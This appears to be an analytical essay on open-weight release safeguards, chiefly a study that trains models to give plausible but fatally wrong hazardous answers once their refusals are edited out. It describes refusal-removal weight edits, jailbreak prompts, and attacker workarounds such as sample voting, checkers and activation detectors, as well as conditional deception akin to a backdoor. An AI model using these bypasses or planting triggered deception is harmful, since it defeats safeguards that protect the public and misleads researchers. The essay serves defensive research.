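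A publisher can also release only part of a model. The user's computer runs some of the layers and the publisher's server runs the rest, so the user still needs the publisher for every answer. Casper and colleagues warn that communication between the two machines slows the model down, and that users may be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small. Nobody knows how much of a large model a publisher would have to keep back to prevent reconstruction.

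Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) shows how short the stages can be. On 5 November 2026, the company made the model available for use and fine-tuning on its own platform and said it intended to release the weights the following week, once external safety testing was complete. A week may be enough to finish tests already under way, but it gives defenders very little time to find and fix weaknesses and is too short to learn much about how people misuse a model. Thinking Machines argues that stages have to move quickly because AI advances so fast that defenders would otherwise be learning from outdated models.

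The company has not settled what evidence should let a model move to the next stage, or what should stop it. In July it promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions, in which it would need to explain why waiting had made a release safer. Thinking Machines observes that a model held back today can become less risky as the world changes. Defenders may have fixed the flaws that the model might exploit. Someone else may also have released an equally dangerous model, in which case the delayed release would add little risk but nobody would be any safer.

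## A language model that gives wrong answers once its refusals are removed

OpenAI could release gpt-oss even assuming that users would remove its refusals, because without them the model still added little to what other open models could do. A publisher whose model is well ahead of the others can't make that argument. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) proposes that such a publisher train its model to refuse dangerous requests as usual but give plausible wrong answers once someone has disabled the refusals.

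Attackers remove refusals by editing the model's weights, which leaves most of its knowledge in place. Public tools can do this in minutes on a home computer, and CTC Sentinel (2026) judges that people can probably remove the guardrails of every open-weight model. Russinovich doesn't try to prevent the removal. He counted the trained model's answers only after an edit had disabled its refusals, and when an edit failed, he looked for a stronger one. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) instead tries to mislead the editing tool so that the refusals survive. According to Russinovich, attackers who adapt to that defence still succeed 65 percent of the time.

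### Deception as a defence

People who defend computer systems have long used deception against intruders they couldn't keep out. In the 1980s, the astronomer Clifford Stoll planted invented documents on a laboratory's computer to keep a hacker reading. Some systems store false passwords, called honeywords, beside each user's real one, so that someone who steals the list doesn't know which to use. For this to work, intruders must be unable to tell the false material from the real, and the deception must still be useful after they learn that it exists.

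A downloaded model sends nothing back to its publisher, so the publisher never finds out whether the wrong answers fooled anyone. A planted document or password, by contrast, can alert its owner when someone uses it.

The deception also has to be in the weights. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a separate system that answers attackers with harmless text made to look like a successful attack, but anyone running an open model could leave that system out. *Training with Honeypots* instead trains the model itself to fail in less dangerous ways, using answers that look harmful to automated judges but have little practical value. On average, this reduced both the number of successful attacks and the usefulness of the harmful answers that remained.

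### What the user has and lacks

In the *Fool's Gold* threat model, the publisher releases only the trained version and keeps the original private, so the user cannot compare the two. The user can inspect and change every weight, knows how the method works and can generate as many answers as they like, but has no reliable way to tell which answers are right.

A user's information budget is how much they can find out without the model. Russinovich distinguishes three budgets. To illustrate them, suppose the model gives a convincing cake recipe with the wrong oven temperature.

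| Information budget | In the cake example | Place in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| No verified facts | The user can only compare the model's recipes with each other | Main claim |
| A checker for candidate answers | Someone will say whether 180 degrees is right, but won't suggest a temperature | Measured, for checkers that cover some or all of the details |
| An outside source of correct answers | The user has a cookbook | Outside the main claim |

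The threat model also excludes fine-tuning on answers the user already knows are correct, and prompts that bypass the released model's refusals without changing its weights.

### Tying the wrong answers to the removal

Training updates a single set of weights to produce two behaviours. The software simulates removing the refusals and rewards the model for plausible wrong answers in that state. It also runs the model without the simulated removal and penalises it for departing from the original model's refusals or answers to ordinary requests.

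Russinovich tested the idea by training two versions of Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker, a fixed piece of text, in response to certain prompts. One version learned the marker during simulated removal of its refusals, and the other learned it through ordinary training. Both had the same constraints on normal behaviour.

| How the model learned the marker | Responses with the marker, normal model | Responses with the marker, after removal |
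|---|---|---|
| During simulated removal | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| In the ordinary way | 78.31% | 0.14% |

These figures cover three training runs for each version, with 101 new prompts per run. The edit switched off the marker that the model had learned through ordinary training, which suggests that it might also switch off wrong answers taught that way. But producing one fixed text is much easier than inventing a different convincing error for every request, so the 99.98 percent is weak evidence of how often the wrong answers would appear.

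To make the wrong answers, Russinovich removed the original model's refusals and collected its answers to dangerous requests. The edited model then rewrote each answer to make one critical detail false, such as a quantity or the order of the steps. It was supposed to leave the rest unchanged and add no disclaimers or other signs of the change. The model being trained learned these altered answers over 300 updates.

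After this first stage, only about 20 to 40 percent of answers had serious errors. In the second stage, with the refusals removed, the software generated 16 answers to each training request, and a judge model sorted them into flawed and usable answers. Training then made the flawed answers more likely and the usable ones less likely. This stage ran for up to eight rounds and stopped early if errors no longer increased or if the model became too unhelpful with harmless requests. Without the first stage, the second produced serious errors in less than 5 percent of answers.

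### How often the answers failed

The main results concern chemical and biological hazards. A judge model, GPT-4.1, checked three to seven critical details in each answer. It counted an answer as fatally flawed if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. The table shows how often answers were fatally flawed after the refusals were removed, on requests that were not in the training data.

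| Model | With deceptive training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.9% | 18.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 85.7% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65.4% | 6.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61.7% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.2% | 13.6% |

Russinovich had required in advance that at least 40 percent of answers have fatal flaws, and had set limits on the damage to refusals, helpfulness and school maths. Seven of the eight models passed, though two were so close to the helpfulness limit that they may have passed by chance. In the seven that passed, 51 to 90 percent of answers had fatal flaws, 27 to 84 percentage points more than without the deceptive training.

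The deceptive training accounts for only part of gpt-oss's 72.6 percent result, because nearly half of that model's answers were already wrong. On 100 requests not used in training or selection, the training raised the rate of wrong answers by 13.5 points, from 49.7 to 63.2 percent.

An expert on chemical and biological weapons checked a sample of the answers without knowing the judge's verdicts. The expert agreed with 86 percent of the fatal verdicts but found fatal flaws in 40 percent of the answers the judge had passed. If the judge misses errors at the same rate with and without the training, both columns of the table are too low and the difference between them is too large. An earlier version of the paper, which covered seven of the models, estimated that using the expert's standard would roughly halve the effect, to between 12 and 38 points for the six models that had passed. That is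 still a clear effect, but the estimate depends on one expert's reading of about a hundred answers.

### Finding a right answer among many

Even if 90 percent of a model's answers to a technical question were fatally flawed, 64 independent answers would almost certainly include at least one that was not. But the user may not know which of the 64 fluent answers are right, whereas a THEMIS user can see which pictures got past the block.

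Choosing among whole answers worked badly on Qwen3-14B. Russinovich tried taking the answer that agreed best with the others, and separately tried asking GPT-4.1 to pick one. With four answers to choose from, methods of this kind found one without a fatal flaw at most 18 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 did much better on an earlier version of the 122-billion-weight model, recovering about half as many good answers as it did without the deceptive training.

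The attacker did better by combining answers, taking the value that appeared most often in 64 samples for each critical detail. This produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of requests on Qwen3-14B, 25 percent on gemma-4-31B and 62.5 percent on Qwen3.5-27B. Each model was tested on only 24 requests, so 8.3 percent is two requests. The earlier version of the paper reported 16 percent for Qwen3-14B on a separate set of 50 requests, compared with 74 percent without the deceptive training.

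These figures may be too low, because the test compared each answer with a single reference procedure and counted other valid procedures as failures. For three of the eight models, the test was unusable because even the versions without deceptive training scored too low on it.

Agreement between answers was a poor guide to correctness on Qwen3-14B. Russinovich tried 74 requests and accepted only procedures with a clear majority for each detail. Of the 15 that qualified, ten contained a critical error. Training had taught the model to repeat some of its false values, so a false value could be the majority answer. On Qwen3.5-27B, 13 of 24 procedures qualified and all 13 were correct.

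An attacker does better with a way to check the model's answers. On Qwen3-14B, an attacker with a perfect checker for every critical detail got a fully correct procedure for 41.7 percent of the 24 requests. With a checker for half the details, the rate fell to 16.1 percent. Without one, it was 4.2 percent, counting only procedures that the attacker had enough agreement to accept. The attacker often failed even with the perfect checker because the correct value for 20 of the 100 details never appeared in 64 samples, and a checker can't supply a missing value.

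### Whether an unreliable source is worthless

Russinovich argues that a model loses its value to an attacker if it is often wrong and the attacker can't tell which answers are wrong. Acting on an answer in these subjects takes time and resources, so an attacker can't try everything the model suggests.

Whether this is true depends on the cost of trying. Let q be the chance that an answer works, C the cost of trying it and V the value of success to the attacker. An attempt is worthwhile if

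q · V > C.

If an answer works whenever the judge finds no fatal flaw, the deceptive training lowers q from about 0.81 to 0.10 on Qwen3-14B, and from 0.87 to 0.49 on Qwen3.5-27B. If an attempt costs a fifth of what success is worth, the attacker should give up on the first model but not on the second, where success would take two attempts on average instead of slightly more than one. Answers to the same request tend to repeat errors, so the attacker might need more attempts than this. The attacker could also lose far more than materials if a failed attempt injures them or alerts the police.

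The argument therefore holds for expensive projects and high error rates, but "worthless" is too strong for the models near 50 percent. Russinovich's claims have become more modest. The earlier version said nobody could rely on any hazardous answer from such a model without checking it. The current version calls the method "not a universal barrier to extraction" and claims only that single answers from Qwen3.5-27B are less reliable.

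The wrong answers still contain some correct information. In the models where Russinovich could measure this, 12 to 37 percent of the critical details in an answer were right, compared with about 52 percent without the training. Someone who already knows part of the subject might get useful leads from such an answer and recognise some of the errors. The method therefore protects best against novices, who are also the focus of OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology.

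A detector that read the internal activity of Qwen3-14B separated flawed answers from usable ones well, so the claim that nothing marks the wrong answers also needs qualifying. A version that needed no labelled examples did almost as well, provided the user knew which layers to read. A simple classifier that used only the text also worked, but it needed many answers already labelled right or wrong. Filtering by internal activity discarded about seven of every eight answers, and combining the rest still rarely gave a complete procedure. A novice working alone might not manage to build such a detector, but an expert could build and share one.

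### Ways to avoid the deception

An attacker may not need to edit the weights. When Russinovich used a misleading prompt on the released Qwen3-14B, it refused less than 2 percent of dangerous requests, and its answers had fatal flaws about as often as the original model's. Only nine of those answers were both harmful and accurate, so the attack produced little, but the deceptive training did nothing to stop it. Russinovich says this is deliberate, because a model that gave false answers in its normal state would no longer behave like the original. That reason accounts for the limit but doesn't help a publisher whose model is easy to trick, since the attacker will choose whichever method works best.

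Further training without correct answers was less successful. Rewarding the edited Qwen3-14B for compliance left fatal flaws in more than half of its answers. Fine-tuning it on harmless laboratory procedures reduced the share of answers with fatal flaws from 83 to 42 percent, but the answers became vaguer, and the share of correct details stayed at about 16 percent.

Outside sources are a bigger weakness. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the number of models on Hugging Face edited to remove refusals grew about tenfold between 2024 and May 2026. A user who doubts one model can ask another of similar ability. Russinovich did not test pooling answers from several edited models, and accepts that the defence cannot handle an outside source of correct values.

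The defence therefore matters most when the new model knows something that no other available model does. The argument from alternatives fails in that same case, so the two approaches could complement each other. The protection lasts only until someone releases an equally knowledgeable model without the deception.

### Wrong answers that are themselves dangerous

A procedure that fails to make a weapon can still injure the person who tries it, or people nearby. The training selects errors that stop the procedure from working, but doesn't guarantee that it fails safely.

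Russinovich had a judge model compare 1,408 of the invented wrong answers with the correct procedures. It rated 58 percent as inert or safer and 8.8 percent as plausibly more dangerous. Most of the rest seemed about equally dangerous. In a sample of 448 answers that the trained models gave after their refusals were removed, 6.9 percent seemed more dangerous. Among the fatal errors that models without the training made on their own, 1.3 percent did, so the deliberate errors were about five times as likely to add danger.

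Russinovich replies that without the defence the same user would mostly receive working instructions. This reply is strong if the user is an attacker who could carry out those instructions and would harm many people. It is weaker if the user is a curious teenager who would never have completed the correct procedure but might be hurt trying the false one.

The earlier version also proposed screening out the more dangerous errors during training. On the 122-billion-weight model, the screen excluded 4 to 5 percent of candidates in each round, but a language model did the screening and nobody tested the procedures. The current version treats safe failure as an unsolved problem and says deployment would need stronger supervision of the wrong answers than the paper provides.

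### People with legitimate reasons

Some people remove refusals for lawful work. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on military questions written by US Army and special forces veterans, and found that the models rejected up to 98.2 percent of them. Removing refusals from a version of gpt-oss-20b trained for military use raised its answer rate by 66.5 percentage points. If its publisher had used deceptive training, some of those new answers might have been confidently wrong, and legitimate users might not have known to look elsewhere, as they would after a refusal.

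The errors also spread beyond the subjects in the training data. When Russinovich gave the edited Qwen3-14B 200 requests for help with other kinds of harm, 41 percent of its answers had fatal flaws, compared with 8 percent without the training. The training may also affect people who never remove the refusals. With its refusals intact, the trained gpt-oss-20b gave a wrong specific value on harmless laboratory questions about 5 percentage points more often than without the training. The average loss of accuracy across seven models was only about 1 point, but a laboratory using gpt-oss would have reason to object to the added errors.

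Safety researchers also remove refusals, to find out what a model could do for an attacker, and the deliberately wrong answers could mislead them in either direction. With its refusals removed, Qwen3-14B got 0.74 out of 1 from an automatic scorer of harmful answers when it had been trained to give wrong answers, and 0.79 without that training. Yet 91 percent of its answers were fatally flawed with the training, compared with 32 percent without it. A researcher who relied on the score would overestimate the danger. One who checked the facts in a few answers might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge, even though a better prompt or a vote over many samples could still obtain it.

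To protect innocent users, the earlier version of Russinovich's paper requires a notice in the model's documentation and a signal of the model's origin, warning that edited copies may give false answers. Russinovich argues that this disclosure doesn't weaken the defence because the deception doesn't depend on secrecy. Honest users who see the notice can avoid edited copies, and attackers who see it have reason to distrust them. But the publisher can't make people keep the notice when they share edited copies, so many users may never see it.

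People with worse motives could also use the method to train a model to give false information under some other condition. Russinovich acknowledges this, but points out that planting hidden behaviour in a model was already possible and that the paper describes ways to detect it. The release plan in the earlier version included the code but not the false answers or the edited models.

### If a clean twin exists or leaks

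The defence is useless if a copy of the original model is public, because a user can remove the refusals from that copy and get the original answers. The eight models in the experiments are useful as test cases, but applying the training to them now would protect nothing because their originals are already public.

Russinovich therefore recommends the method only for a model's first release, and argues that this is where most of the new risk arises. The restriction is reasonable, but it rules out trying the defence on a model the public already has. It also affects what else the publisher can release. Companies often publish a base version for developers alongside the version trained to follow instructions. If the base version has the same knowledge without the deceptive training, anyone willing to fine-tune it could use it in place of the protected version.

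The publisher must also keep the original model secret for as long as the released model's knowledge is dangerous. It could delete the original, but it needs the original to check whether the released version has become less accurate at ordinary tasks. If it keeps the original, one theft or careless upload would permanently end the protection for every copy already released.
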